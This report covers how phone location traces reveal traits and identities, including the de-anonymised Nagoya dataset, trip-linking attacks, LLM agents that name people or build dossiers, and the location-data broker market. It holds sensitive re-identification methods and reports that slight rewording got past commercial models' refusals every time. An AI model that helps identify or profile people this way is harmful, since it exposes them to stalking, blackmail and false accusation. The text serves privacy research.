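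Religion is easier to infer when someone repeatedly visits a place of worship at the time of a service. One stop near a mosque could be for the bakery next door, but a stay at the same mosque every Friday at midday suggests that the person is there to pray, although they could be a caretaker. The category "spiritual centers" in Wiedemann and colleagues' profiles does not distinguish between religions, but the name of the venue usually does.

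Political leaning can be inferred from a person's attendance at a party's meetings or from the voting record of their home district, which is evidence about their neighbors. The second method uses the location trace only to find a home address, so it gives every resident of the district the same label. If 70 percent of the district's voters support a party, labeling them all supporters will be wrong for the other 30 percent.

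Extroverts in the Copenhagen data were only slightly less predictable on average than other participants. The two groups overlap almost completely, so an unpredictable week is poor evidence that someone is an extrovert.

Rare traits are especially easy to get wrong. Suppose 1 percent of a million phone owners have a certain illness, and a method flags 90 percent of them along with 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so only about 15 percent of the flagged people have the illness. This may satisfy an advertiser, because the flagged people are about 15 times as likely to be ill as the general public, even though the label is probably false for any one of them.

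### Who knows whom

Two traces can also reveal a relationship. Wiedemann and colleagues cite work by Crandall and colleagues (2010) and by Olteanu and colleagues (2016) on how being in the same place at the same time exposes social ties. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, which is simplest here in terms of odds:

odds that two people know each other, after a meeting = odds before × (chance of the meeting if they know each other ÷ chance if they are strangers)

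Suppose 1 in 10,000 pairs of people in a city know each other, and acquaintances are 50 times as likely as strangers to be in the same café at the same hour. One such coincidence raises the probability that two people know each other from 0.01 percent to 0.5 percent. A second, in a different place, raises it to 20 percent, and a third to 93 percent.

Inferring a social tie from shared locations requires that the people coincide at different places and times. Two strangers who take the 08:10 ferry every weekday will coincide about 20 times a month. Phones in the same apartment building at night may belong to a couple or to neighbors who have never spoken, and location data with errors of 10 or 20 meters can't distinguish the two. Co-workers, members of a support group, and patients in a waiting room also look alike in the data, though the type of tie is often the sensitive information.

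Social ties can also help an observer infer personal traits. In Uğurel and colleagues' simplest models, age, income, gender and household size were more closely related to whether people traveled alone or with others than to the other travel patterns they examined. An observer who knows which phones move together would have some information about who travels with others.

### Language models that describe a person

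The classifiers above need training data with known traits. Language models can attempt the task without such data because they already associate places with kinds of people. *HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) turned a week of visits into a written diary with venue names, times and activities, which a model then analyzed in three stages. The model first listed facts from the diary, then interpreted them as a lifestyle, including spending habits and work-life balance, and finally chose an age group, income bracket and education level. For income, it rated five indicators, such as how expensive the person's shops and neighborhoods were, and gave its reasons and a confidence score. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded the work.

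Mistral-7B, the better of two small models, chose the right age group 44 percent of the time, the right income bracket 29 percent of the time, and the right education level 25 percent of the time. Random guessing among the four age groups, six income brackets and five education levels would score 25, 17 and 20 percent. The models did worse on less common groups. Larger models may do better, but the 6,000 people in the test were simulated, so any model was partly recovering the simulation's assumptions about how people of a given age or income move.

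The written reasons make such a guess look better founded than it is. When Xie and colleagues removed either the fact-listing stage or the lifestyle stage, accuracy in predicting income barely changed (from 29.3 percent to 28.9 and 29.0 percent, respectively), so a convincing explanation is little reason to trust the answer more.

Other work is harder to judge. Gao and Wu describe a system that infers a person's occupation from a location trace and writes a narrative of their activities, but they give no quantitative measure of how often it is right. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that earlier predictions of travelers' traits often had low accuracy, and they propose guiding language models with theories of travel behavior. Their paper, *Where You Go is Who You Are*, shares its title with a separate study by Wiedemann and colleagues.

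### The harm of a wrong inference

Wrong labels affect some people more than others. Wang, Carroll and colleagues left food couriers and taxi drivers out of their data because dispatch systems shape where these workers go, but a commercial dataset may well include them. A courier's stops reflect the customers' lives, so a courier who delivers to a clinic every morning can look like a patient with a serious illness. So can a nurse, a cleaner, or a daughter who drives her father to dialysis.

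A wrong trait can make later predictions less accurate. In a second experiment, Wang, Carroll and colleagues asked an OpenAI language model to rank 100 places a person might visit next, given up to six days of that person's history. Adding the person's correct age, gender, occupation and income did not detectably change accuracy. Substituting another person's traits lowered the share of correct first guesses from 20.4 to 15.0 percent. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wu and Wang, in which language models given a person's race or gender changed the destinations they predicted and exaggerated real differences between groups.

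People can rarely contest an inference they don't know exists. A location data broker may sell a health inference without saying how probable it is, and the legal status of inferred data varies between countries. Correcting an inference can also require people to reveal more about their movements. If an insurer's file wrongly lists someone as visiting a clinic every Tuesday morning when they were at a café, the simplest way to prove the error is to show where they were at those times.

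## Linking an anonymous trace to a named person

An analyst can infer where the owner of device 7c1e09 lives, their routine and perhaps an illness without knowing who they are. Sellers of location data often call such records anonymous because they contain no names. To identify the owner, someone has to find the one trace that fits what they know about a person and get the name from a source outside the data. Finding the trace has long been easy, but finding the name used to take a skilled analyst hours. In 2026, several research groups gave that work to AI agents.

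### How few points single out one trace

Suppose an anonymous dataset covers 100,000 phones, including Mara's. She checks in at a climbing gym at 10:42 on a Saturday, and 60 of the phones were there in that half-hour. On Tuesday she posts from the 18:10 ferry, which carried 200 of the phones. If both crowds were random samples of the 100,000, the expected number of phones in both would be 60 × 200 ÷ 100,000 = 0.12, so Mara's trace is probably the only one that fits. Real crowds overlap more than random ones, because some of the other climbers also live across the water.

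Unicity is the share of people in a dataset whom a given number of known points singles out. Mishra and colleagues define it as

U(m) = Pr[ M(P) = 1 ]

Suppose we pick a person at random and draw a set P of m random points from their trace, where a point is a place together with a time. M(P) is the number of traces in the data that contain every point in P. It is at least 1 because the person's own trace always contains them. U(m) is the probability that M(P) = 1, meaning that nobody else's trace contains all m points.

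Thees and colleagues cite the two best-known measurements of how easily a few location points single out a person. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points singled out 95 percent of the 1.5 million people in a mobile phone dataset. In 2021, Farzanehfar and colleagues found that a larger crowd gives little extra protection, since four points still singled out up to 93 percent of people in country-scale data.

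The definition favors the attacker because the known points come from the trace itself. In practice, a phone may have recorded nothing while its owner was at the gym, or the attacker may remember the wrong evening. If each of four known points had an independent 80 percent chance of appearing in the record, all four would appear only 41 percent of the time. An attacker who required a perfect match would then usually miss the right trace, and allowing for errors would make more strangers' traces match.

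### How researchers reversed an anonymized release

YJMob100K is a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 phone users over 75 days. Its publishers said only that the data came from Japan. They replaced coordinates with numbered squares on a 200-by-200 grid, and dates with day numbers from 0 to 74. Mishra and colleagues recovered the city and the dates.

Renumbering the squares does not change the shape of a city, so the researchers compared activity across the grid with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. The publishers might have flipped or rotated the grid, so the researchers tried all eight possible orientations. They merged the squares into 25 large blocks and compared the blocks' ranking by activity with their ranking by population, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical. Nagoya scored close to 1, higher than the other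 nine cities. Pinter and colleagues had also pointed to Nagoya in an earlier analysis.

The researchers then shifted the grid over the map in small steps until the fit stopped improving. They describe the result as precise to the meter, which is hard to accept because the squares are 500 meters wide. The coordinates given for an exhibition hall on Nagoya's harbor also lie well inland, nearly 40 km east of the center of the recovered grid. The researchers' identification of the city is much more reliable than the exact position of each square.

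The researchers worked out the dates from the weekly pattern of activity. For the ten busiest residential squares, they counted the people present in each half-hour of each day, and a clustering algorithm sorted the 75 days into two groups. In one group, activity peaked sharply in the morning and evening, as on a working day, while in the other it rose and fell gently. Runs of five working days and two quiet days showed that day 0 was a Sunday.

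Four of the quiet days were Mondays and one was a Tuesday. The researchers searched Japan's holiday calendar from 2015 to 2024 and found only one starting date, September 15, 2019, that put a public holiday on all five. With that start, the Tuesday fell on October 22, 2019, a holiday for the enthronement of Japan's new emperor.

Other events fit the same calendar. Day 27, when activity in the residential squares was lowest, falls on October 12, 2019, the day Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan. Activity at the exhibition hall surged during six public events, most of all during a motor show with about 206,000 visitors. One Wednesday in November was also grouped with the quiet days, and no holiday explains it, but a single exception hardly weakens the match.

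Mishra and colleagues deliberately did not identify anyone, but what they recovered makes outside knowledge usable. Someone who knows that a colleague went to the motor show needs to know which square is the exhibition hall and which day number is the day of the show to look for them in the data. The table gives the share of users whom someone could single out with different kinds of knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Users singled out |
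|---|---|
| One random place and time | 13% |
| Two random places and times | 97% |
| Home and work squares | 68% |
| Home, work and the most visited other place | 91% |
| Home, work and the two most visited other places | 98% |

The 97 percent figure applies when the attacker knows the exact times. With less precise times, two sightings singled out roughly 75 to 90 percent of users, and three singled out more than 94 percent. Many users whose home and work squares did not single them out were still in a small group, since 88 percent of all users had the same pair of squares as at most four others.

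Unusual places are especially revealing, and about 2,000 users had been to at least one square that nobody else in the data visited. Among users who had visited squares containing sensitive venues, such as hospitals, places of worship and political offices, a user's most visited sensitive square almost never singled them out. The two most visited singled out about 9 percent of these users, and the top three singled out more than half. Nagoya also remained recognizable after the researchers added random noise to every position.

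### Trips that carry no user code

Some publishers delete the user code entirely so that nobody can link one person's trips to each other. Ströbl and Kapp (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, tested whether an attacker could still group the trips by person. They used 1,186 trips by 74 people in Berlin, mainly students, over two weeks in 2022, and 5,101 trips by 73 people in Beijing, many of them Microsoft employees, from 2008. They used the true user codes only to check the results.

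Their method relies on habit. If a trip ends at a street corner and only one trip leaves that corner in the next few hours, the same person probably made both. Trips that leave one spot in the morning or return to it in the evening probably belong to somebody who lives there. These rules produce groups of trips, and a final step merges groups that have unusual destinations in common. It gives each place a weight:

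weight of place g for group u = (share of u's visits that go to g) × log( number of groups ÷ (1 + number of groups that visit g) )

With 74 groups, the logarithm is 0.19 for a station that 60 of them use and 3.2 for a side street that only two of them use, so sharing the side street counts about 17 times as much as sharing the station. Suppose Mara's trips fall into two groups, one starting from her home and the other from her partner's building. A single ride between the two buildings could link the groups.

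The groups seldom mixed different people's trips, but they often split one person's trips among several groups. To see what this meant for individuals, Ströbl and Kapp simulated an attacker who knows four random points from a person's trips and collects every trip in the matching groups. They scored the collection by

F = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of collected trips that belong to the person, and recall (R) is the share of the person's trips that the attacker collected. The median F was 0.72 in Berlin and 0.28 in Beijing, so deleting the codes gave the typical person in the Beijing data real protection but gave the typical person in the Berlin data rather little.

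Some people were much more exposed than the median. Among the quarter of Berlin participants with the highest scores, the attacker recovered about 18 of a person's 21 trips and added only one that belonged to someone else. For the same quarter in Beijing, the attacker recovered 75 of 113 trips and wrongly included 22 others. The number of trips a person contributed made no significant difference. In Beijing, the trips of people who went to places that few others visited were easier to reassemble, though this explained only 14 percent of the variation between people.

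Many apps let users cut off the ends of their trips to hide where they live. When Ströbl and Kapp removed 100 to 300 meters from both ends of every trip, the median F fell by 0.15 in Berlin but rose slightly in Beijing.

Both groups were small, and the members of each shared a campus or an employer. Ströbl and Kapp argue that this made the attack harder, because students at one university visit many of the same places. Most outsiders would also know fewer than four exact GPS points for a person. Someone acquainted with the person is more likely to know the places both of them visit than a random sample of the person's week.

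### Being unique is not being identified

A trace can be unique in a dataset without being linked to a named person. De Montjoye and colleagues reported that four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of 1.1 million people in credit-card records. In a 2016 exchange in *Science*, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer objected that being unique in a sample is not the same as being identified, and that established anonymization methods could have protected the data. De Montjoye and Pentland replied that those methods fail on records this detailed.

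The objection about samples has force when the attacker doesn't know whether the target is in the data. Nagoya has about 2.3 million residents, and the YJMob100K grid extends far beyond the city, so the dataset covers at most about 4 percent of the people there. Suppose 17 other residents share Mara's home and work squares. If she is in the data, the probability that none of them is

(1 − 0.04)¹⁷ = 0.50

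Mara's pair of home and work squares would look unique half the time, even though 18 people have it. If an attacker finds a single trace with that pair and cannot tell which of the 18 people it belongs to, the probability that it is Mara's is only about 6 percent. Many of the 68 percent of users with unique home and work squares are probably in this position.

One more fact can remove most of the doubt. Suppose the trace also shows a stop at the climbing gym when Mara checked in, and only one resident in 1,000 was there at that time. The odds that the trace is hers rise from 1:17 to 1,000:17, a probability of about 98 percent. The objection is also weaker when the attacker knows the target is in the data, as an employer does with records from a company phone.

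Unicity measures how easily a trace could be linked to a person, not how often anyone does it. To make the link, an attacker also needs an outside source that includes names, such as a register of residents, a company's staff page, a timestamped post under a real name, or an ex-partner's memory. Krumm's 2007 test named only about 5 percent of its drivers, largely because the service that converted positions into addresses was inaccurate and the phone directory had many gaps.

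People do get identified when suitable sources exist. Ströbl and Kapp cite Culnane and colleagues (2019), who recognized several people in a supposedly anonymous set of smart card records using a little public information. Each match gave them a person's movements over several years.

### Agents that look for the name

Thees and colleagues' agents named 18 of 43 consenting Swiss volunteers using only their location traces and public sources. The researchers had not chosen the volunteers for their visibility online. Public registers listed 19 of the 43 as residents, other websites gave the names and home addresses of 17, and company websites named 33.

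The agents work in a fixed order. They estimate where the phone's owner lives and works, convert both places into addresses, and check what kind of building the home is in. They can reach a firm answer for a single-family house but may have to end the search at a large apartment block. They then look for people with a public connection to both addresses, and for independent evidence about the best candidate. They stop whenever the evidence is too weak. Later stages cannot change the addresses chosen earlier, which keeps the agents from adjusting the location to suit a promising name.

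The researchers also searched for each volunteer by hand to find out who could be named at all. The table compares their findings with the agents' answers.

| What the manual search showed | Agents named a person | Agents named a household | Agents gave no identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person could be named | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Only a household could be named | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
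| Neither could be named | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The agents therefore correctly named 18 of the 25 people who could be identified, or 72 percent, and gave one wrong name. In two of the five cases where they wrongly gave up, they had found the right name but judged the evidence too weak. A less cautious attacker would have named those two people too, but probably also given some wrong names. Workplaces seem to have helped where homes alone were ambiguous. Only 21 of the 43 volunteers lived in single-household buildings, so at least four of the 25 who could be identified shared a building with other households.

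Each attempt cost an average of $2.24 and took 17 minutes without human help. The 43 attempts cost about $96 in total, or a little over $5 per correct name. If the same rates held for a million phones, the agents would produce about 419,000 correct names and 23,000 wrong ones for $2.24 million. This illustrates scale and is not a forecast, because the sample was small and may not represent the public. With only 43 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 42 percent success rate is roughly 28 to 57 percent, and the volunteers came from a convenience sample.

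The researchers also simulated the traces, generating three weeks of readings with random errors and gaps modeled on a real broker's dataset. They added leisure stops unrelated to the volunteers' lives. A real trace might have noisier positions, making the address harder to find, but it would also contain real habits, such as a weekly evening at a sports club that publishes its members' names.

The agents relied on Swiss directories and a federal register that records how many dwellings each building has. Many other countries have similar sources, but the agents would have to use weaker evidence where none exist. The researchers ran each case only once, so it is unknown how much the answers would vary between runs. They also did not time a human analyst on the same traces. The test shows that the agents are cheap, but not how much faster or more accurate they are than a person.

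Cost and model refusals may not prevent such attacks for long. Thees and colleagues note that their results depend on the safety filters of the model they used, and that websites may block automated searches at a larger scale. But they expect that models with downloadable weights could soon do much of the work on an attacker's own computer, where no provider would have a record of it.

### Matching accounts by what people write

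A trace may lead to an anonymous account. If device 7c1e09 was at the climbing gym when mara_k checked in, but nobody knows who mara_k is, the attacker has only linked one pseudonym to another. The account's posts may then reveal who mara_k is.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested language models on deanonymization. In one test, an agent with full internet access received only a pseudonymous profile or conversation. It re-identified users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and people in a published set of anonymized interviews. In other tests, the models had to find the same person in two collections of text. They found up to 68 percent of the true matches at 90 percent precision, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

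At those rates, if 1,000 people appeared in both collections, the models would match 680 of them correctly and make about 76 false matches. The share they find falls as the number of candidates grows. According to iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each*, the researchers projected that the models would find about 35 percent of matches at the same precision among a million candidates. For the same 1,000 people, that would be 350 correct matches and about 39 false ones. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that some users could be identified even on a large platform.

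The interviews were a harder and more realistic test, because the agent had to find a person among everyone on the internet. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen reports that the agent identified 9 of 125 interviewees, or about 7 percent, but cautions that the researchers confirmed the nine by hand because there is no list of the interviewees' true identities to check against.

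Commercial models sometimes refused to help, but iTnews reports that small changes to the requests overcame the refusals each time. Misuse is also hard to detect, because individual steps such as summarizing a profile look like ordinary use.

None of these tests used location records, but they matter for traces because a post with a named author and a known time is the kind of outside point used to measure unicity. Each account that an attacker links to a real person can add several such points.

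### From a name to a dossier

An attacker, such as a stalker, may also start with a name and search for other information about that person. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from little more than a person's name and their university or employer. It assembled a profile within ten minutes for under $3, and over 90 percent of the facts were accurate.

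In December, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) went further in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, with an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. The agent matched professional investigators in answering intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and locations, at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them as highly accurate and gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to do the same work.

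*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that three experienced investigators and the agent in the study researched seven volunteers and answered 88 questions. The investigators averaged 55 percent after about four hours per volunteer, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78 percent for $70. The investigators could use their professional tools and AI, but they could not visit anyone or make phone calls. Seven volunteers are also too few to show how the agent would do on people who leave little behind online.

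The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 people at roughly $100 each. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photos. Of the 89 volunteers who read theirs in full, 80 percent found at least one item that shocked them, and 27 percent thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. These readers were best placed to check the facts about themselves, but they had agreed to be investigated and may not be typical.

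The agent worked out one man's home address from his family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. He said he didn't think the address was "recorded anywhere on the internet". The agent also occasionally uncovered affairs and hidden relatives. One dossier included a timeline showing that two relationships had overlapped.

Planting false information had little effect in a small test. For one volunteer, the researchers used false details that included a changed hometown and birth year on social media and a paper thanking an invented girlfriend. According to 爱范儿, the dossier described him as deliberately obscuring his details. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking her story raised the agent's costs by about 5 percent.

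A dossier could also help someone find a person's trace. Home and work squares alone singled out 68 percent of the users in YJMob100K, and an agent that starts from a name can often discover both places. Anyone with a broker's dataset could then look for a phone that is usually at one address at night and at the other during working hours. Thees and colleagues tested only the opposite direction, from trace to name, so there is no measured success rate for this route. The sampling problem also applies, because the person may not be in the dataset, and the search could instead find a neighbor with the same employer.

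Even accurate dossiers often contain mistakes. 爱范儿 reports that 97 percent of the readers found at least one error in theirs. The agent identified a family cat's Facebook account as a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, which the participant said could ruin a career. The readers judged that 13 percent of the false statements they assessed could cause significant harm. An error in linking a trace would be harder to notice, because the person it concerns never sees the result. Thees and colleagues' agents named one person wrongly. Had the traces been real, three weeks of a stranger's movements would have been attached to that person's name.

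## How location data is collected, sold and used

Thees and colleagues gave their agents simulated location traces, but real traces are for sale. The market exists because free apps earn money from advertising, and ad space sells for more when bidders know where the phone is. Data collected to place ads then reaches buyers who use it for other purposes.

### From the phone to the buyer

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, if an Android user gives an app, such as a free weather app, permission for precise location, the app gets their position to within about 50 meters, and sometimes within 3. Permission for approximate location gives the app an area of about 3 square kilometers.

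To show ads, the app's developer has added a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code from an advertising company. Android has no separate location permission for SDKs, so the SDK gets the same location access as the app.

When the app has space for an ad, the kit sends a request to an online marketplace that auctions the space almost instantly. The request can include Mara's position and her phone's advertising ID, a code that Apple's or Google's software assigns to each phone and the user can reset. The marketplace may pass the request to thousands of potential advertisers. Only the winner shows Mara an ad, but the losing bidders also receive her position and can store it.

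Some location data brokers join these auctions mainly to collect the requests. Others pay developers to build the broker's software kit into an app, or receive the data directly from the app company's servers. The route affects what a broker learns. An auction happens only when an app loads an ad, so it reveals where Mara was when she used her phone. The reading from 02:15, while she slept, would more likely come from an app with permission to record location in the background.

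The broker groups the positions by advertising ID, which turns scattered requests into a trace. These traces are much sparser than one reading every five minutes. A sample from Germany that reporters obtained in 2024 held more than 3 billion positions for 11 million advertising IDs over about two months, or roughly five per ID per day. The broker gave the sample away as a preview of a live feed that cost about $14,000 a month.

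Companies that collect, sell or buy location data may not know the whole route it takes. In 2025, hackers exposed data from the broker Gravy Analytics that pointed to thousands of apps as possible sources. Many of the developers told journalists they had never dealt with the company, which is plausible if it took the data from ad auctions. The source of the German sample is also disputed. According to 404 Media's *The Murky Ad-Tech World Powering Surveillance of US Military Personnel*, the Florida broker that supplied the sample, Datastream Group, told a US senator that the data came from a Lithuanian advertising firm, which denies it. CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* treats the Lithuanian sale as established, but the conflicting statements leave it unsettled.

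### Advertising kits that share location by default

In August 2026, Lena Cohen and Bill Budington of EFF published an investigation of the public instructions for dozens of widely used Android advertising kits. They identified four whose makers acknowledge collecting location by default whenever the app has permission. A developer who uses one of these kits and never opens the settings therefore shares users' locations without deciding to. EFF cites several studies in which developers tended to keep default settings.

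| Kit | Reach claimed by its maker | What the instructions told developers |
|---|---|---|
| InMobi | More than 2 billion users | Ad views that include location usually earn more, and apps should request precise location |
| BidMachine | More than 600 million users | The kit can track location automatically to improve ads |
| Verve HyBid | More than 1.5 billion users | Location tracking is on by default |
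| Huawei Petal Ads | More than 85,000 apps | Apps should obtain location permission to raise revenue |

The investigators then tested two apps containing BidMachine's kit, a QR code scanner with more than 50 million downloads and a speedometer with more than 10 million. They routed a test phone's traffic through a computer that could read it, and saw both apps send precise coordinates to a BidMachine address. BidMachine's guidance on Google Play disclosures had said that the kit did not collect precise location. The company corrected the guidance after EFF contacted it, but kept the default.

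Verve told EFF that its kit never reports a position more precisely than a radius of 1,850 feet (564 meters), the distance at which California's privacy law stops treating a location as precise. The kit's code is public, and EFF confirmed that it rounds coordinates to two decimal places, which leaves a square up to 1.1 km wide. Rounding hides Mara's building, but a few nights of rounded positions would still show which square she lives in. In the Nagoya data, knowing the 500-meter squares where people lived and worked was enough to single out 68 percent of users.

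EFF's investigation provides strong evidence about the kits' default settings, because the companies' own instructions describe them. The evidence about actual transmissions covers two apps and one kit. EFF did not follow the coordinates past BidMachine's address, so it did not show that a broker received them. EFF chose the four kits because of their defaults, and many other kits require the developer to switch location sharing on.

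### What reporters found in free samples

The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* describes how Nicolas Baudoux of the Belgian newspaper L'Echo found a colleague's movements in a free sample from a data broker. The sample covered two weeks of 2025 and held about 100 million positions from a million devices. The German journalist Ingo Dachwitz, who had allowed a weather app to use his location, found his own movements in a similar sample.

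A third case involves Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist living in exile in Berlin, who has been followed and threatened there. In April 2026, German media reported that a free sample of location data showed her home and other places she visited. She fears that the Egyptian authorities used such data to find her. The sample shows that this was possible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The Egyptian embassy did not answer questions from the Committee to Protect Journalists.

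Dachwitz's outlet netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk began publishing such findings in 2024 as the "Databroker Files". *Targeting the EU*, a later part of the series produced with L'Echo and other partners, used two free samples with about 278 million positions from Belgium. The table gives the counts for three sites in Brussels.

| Site | Devices | Positions | Positions per device |
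|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission headquarters | 264 | about 2,000 | about 8 |
| European Parliament | 756 | about 5,800 | about 8 |
| NATO headquarters | 543 | about 9,600 | about 18 |

The reporters identified the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior posts. They looked for places where one device's positions clustered, then checked doorbell signs, the telephone directory and websites that named the residents. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed their home, workplace and movements. A journalist and a digital rights activist also confirmed their own records, although the activist appeared in the data only once.

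The reporters did not say how many devices they tried, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the five people they identified. The samples also contain errors. Brokers sometimes attach invented advertising IDs to real positions to make a dataset look larger, so the 2.6 million IDs in the Belgian data may represent fewer phones. Joseph Cox of 404 Media, who has covered the trade for years, told CPJ that purchased data may need cleaning before it is useful.

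### Soldiers and spies

The German sample exposed military staff in the same way. Reporters found 12,313 devices that appeared to have spent time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany, according to a letter to the Pentagon from US Senator Wyden and other members of Congress (Wyden, 2026). *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking U.S. Soldiers and Spies* (Cameron and Mehrotra, 2024) describes tracking American personnel to their homes and their children's schools. Lawfare reports that the journalists saw 189 devices inside one high-security installation and four phones from Ramstein Air Base visiting brothels, which could expose their owners to blackmail. It notes that a hostile state could have done the same tracking.

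By 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil" its personnel, according to written answers reproduced in Wyden's letter. The answers do not separate targeting from surveillance or link any attack to purchased data, although the letter presents them as confirmation that adversaries are using the data to target troops.

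The reports still led to changes. The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026) reports that the Air Force, the Army and US Special Operations Command had disabled advertising IDs on various devices by September. An advertising technology specialist quoted in the article expects this to keep the devices' data out of bulk sales, but warns that apps could still track them in more complicated ways.

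### Health, sexuality and marketing labels

The evidence that health marketers use location data is weaker than headlines suggest. *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) describes a San Diego patient who had finished treatment for leukemia. During visits to the oncologist, the patient's phone showed ads for juice cleanses and for clinics in Mexico promising recovery with little chemotherapy. The patient blames data brokers for combining location with other data and selling the inference. That is possible, but web searches or pharmacy purchases could also have produced the ads, and the article does not trace any of them to a location record.

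Some marketing labels refer to sensitive groups. CPJ describes a 2021 dataset from Xandr, an advertising marketplace that later became part of Microsoft, with audience categories such as "uk_femalejournalists". The label shows that someone sorted people this way, but not whether they used location data, a trained model or magazine subscriptions, or how many of the people in the category were journalists.

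Popular Science's *How data brokers threaten your privacy* describes the best-documented case of harm to one person from location data. The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used purchased location data linked to the dating app Grindr to match a phone to a priest, who resigned. The buyer, the inference and the result are all public.

### What governments buy

Government agencies can buy the data through software that makes it searchable. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) investigates one such system, sold by the American company Penlink. Its customers include Hungarian domestic intelligence, which has used it since at least 2022, and the national police of El Salvador. Citizen Lab obtained a leaked proposal that advertises records from up to 500 million devices. Risky Business' *It is time to ban sale of precise geolocation* recounts an example from the proposal, in which a man's phone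 in Abu Dhabi reported its position up to 12 times a day. The proposal is a sales document and may overstate what the product can do. Penlink disputes Citizen Lab's findings and says that its suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive locations.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped buying phone location data in 2023 but has since resumed, according to a letter from members of Congress in *Van Hollen joins Wyden, Espaillat and over 65 Democrats*, a release from a senator's office. The FBI also buys this data. The Washington Times (2026) reports that its director, Kash Patel, told senators in March that the purchases had produced "valuable intelligence", and that his predecessor told Congress in 2023 that the bureau was not buying it. Neither agency has published what it inferred from the data or about whom, so outsiders cannot check the claimed benefit or count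 the mistakes.

CPJ's interviews contain some evidence of pressure to misuse these tools. One person told CPJ they had refused a request to track a journalist in the United States. Another journalist, Jack Poulson, lost a source inside a surveillance company after the source realized that their two phones might reveal their meeting.

Several companies have reportedly developed spyware that infects a phone through an advertisement, but two people who investigated it told CPJ that nobody had publicly confirmed an infection. Ordinary tracking is also hard to confirm, because buying a person's location data leaves no trace on their phone.

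### Routes that people publish themselves

Fitness apps can expose people even when no data broker is involved. Strava's heatmap showed only combined routes, but many users also publish individual workouts under their own names. In 2018, the Dutch outlet De Correspondent and the investigative group Bellingcat showed that a public map from Polar, another fitness company, exposed the names of more than 6,000 people who had exercised at military bases and other sensitive sites. Workouts that started and ended at the same house showed where many of them lived. Polar took the map offline.

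In 2024, the French newspaper Le Monde used public Strava profiles to identify bodyguards of the French, American and Russian presidents. Runs recorded by President Macron's bodyguards revealed that he had spent a weekend in the seaside town of Honfleur in 2021, a private trip that was not on his official schedule.

### How much of this needed machine learning

In most of these cases, people did the key step with a map and a directory. Webloc automates more of the process. According to CyberInsider's *Webloc surveillance system tracks millions using mobile ad data*, it infers homes and workplaces from repeated patterns and connects devices that move together. Counting rules can do both, so this description does not show that Webloc uses trained models. CPJ says that AI has "supercharged" surveillance of journalists, but AI found none of the traced journalists that CPJ describes.

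The Brussels reporters checked devices by hand, but AI agents could do this work in future. At the $2.24 per attempt that Thees and colleagues measured, running agents on all 1,563 devices counted at the three Brussels sites would cost about $3,500. The success rate might be lower than in the Swiss test, because the free samples are sparse and contain false IDs. Even so, cost would no longer limit a search to the most interesting targets.

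### Benefits, and the data they require

Many public uses need only totals, such as how many people moved from one district to another. Analysts can estimate that from a sample of phones:

people moving from i to j = phones moving from i to j × (population of i ÷ phones observed in i)

If 2,000 of the 10,000 phones in a district of 50,000 people move to the next town, the estimate is that 10,000 people moved. The estimate is wrong if phone owners move differently from everyone else, which may happen when the poorest residents have no phone.

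After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, Bengtsson and colleagues used the positions of 1.9 million SIM cards to estimate that about 630,000 people had left Port-au-Prince within 19 days. Their estimate of where these people had gone agreed well with a later United Nations survey. Relief agencies needed to know how many people had arrived in each area, so the phone company could release only those counts and keep the individual records.

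Epidemic research sometimes needs more detailed data than it publishes. Wesolowski and colleagues (2012) used a year of records from nearly 15 million Kenyan phones to map how travelers carry malaria parasites between regions. The calculation required individual trips because the risk depends on how long a person stays in an infected area, but the resulting map showed only flows between regions. Google's mobility reports during the COVID-19 pandemic gave the percentage change in visits to places such as shops, workplaces and parks in each region, so health departments did not need to see anyone's trace.

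Transport planners need passenger counts to decide how many trains to run, but to learn which routes people take, they have to link several records of the same phone. Transport for London did this for four weeks in 2016 with Wi-Fi signals at 54 Underground stations, and found that passengers took at least 18 different routes between King's Cross and Waterloo. Planners only need to link records within a journey to learn this, so each phone's identifying code could change every day without affecting the result.

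Advertising pays for many free apps, and trade groups cite this in its defense. But showing Mara an ad for a nearby café requires only her rough position at that moment, not a permanent code that links that position to where she slept last night.

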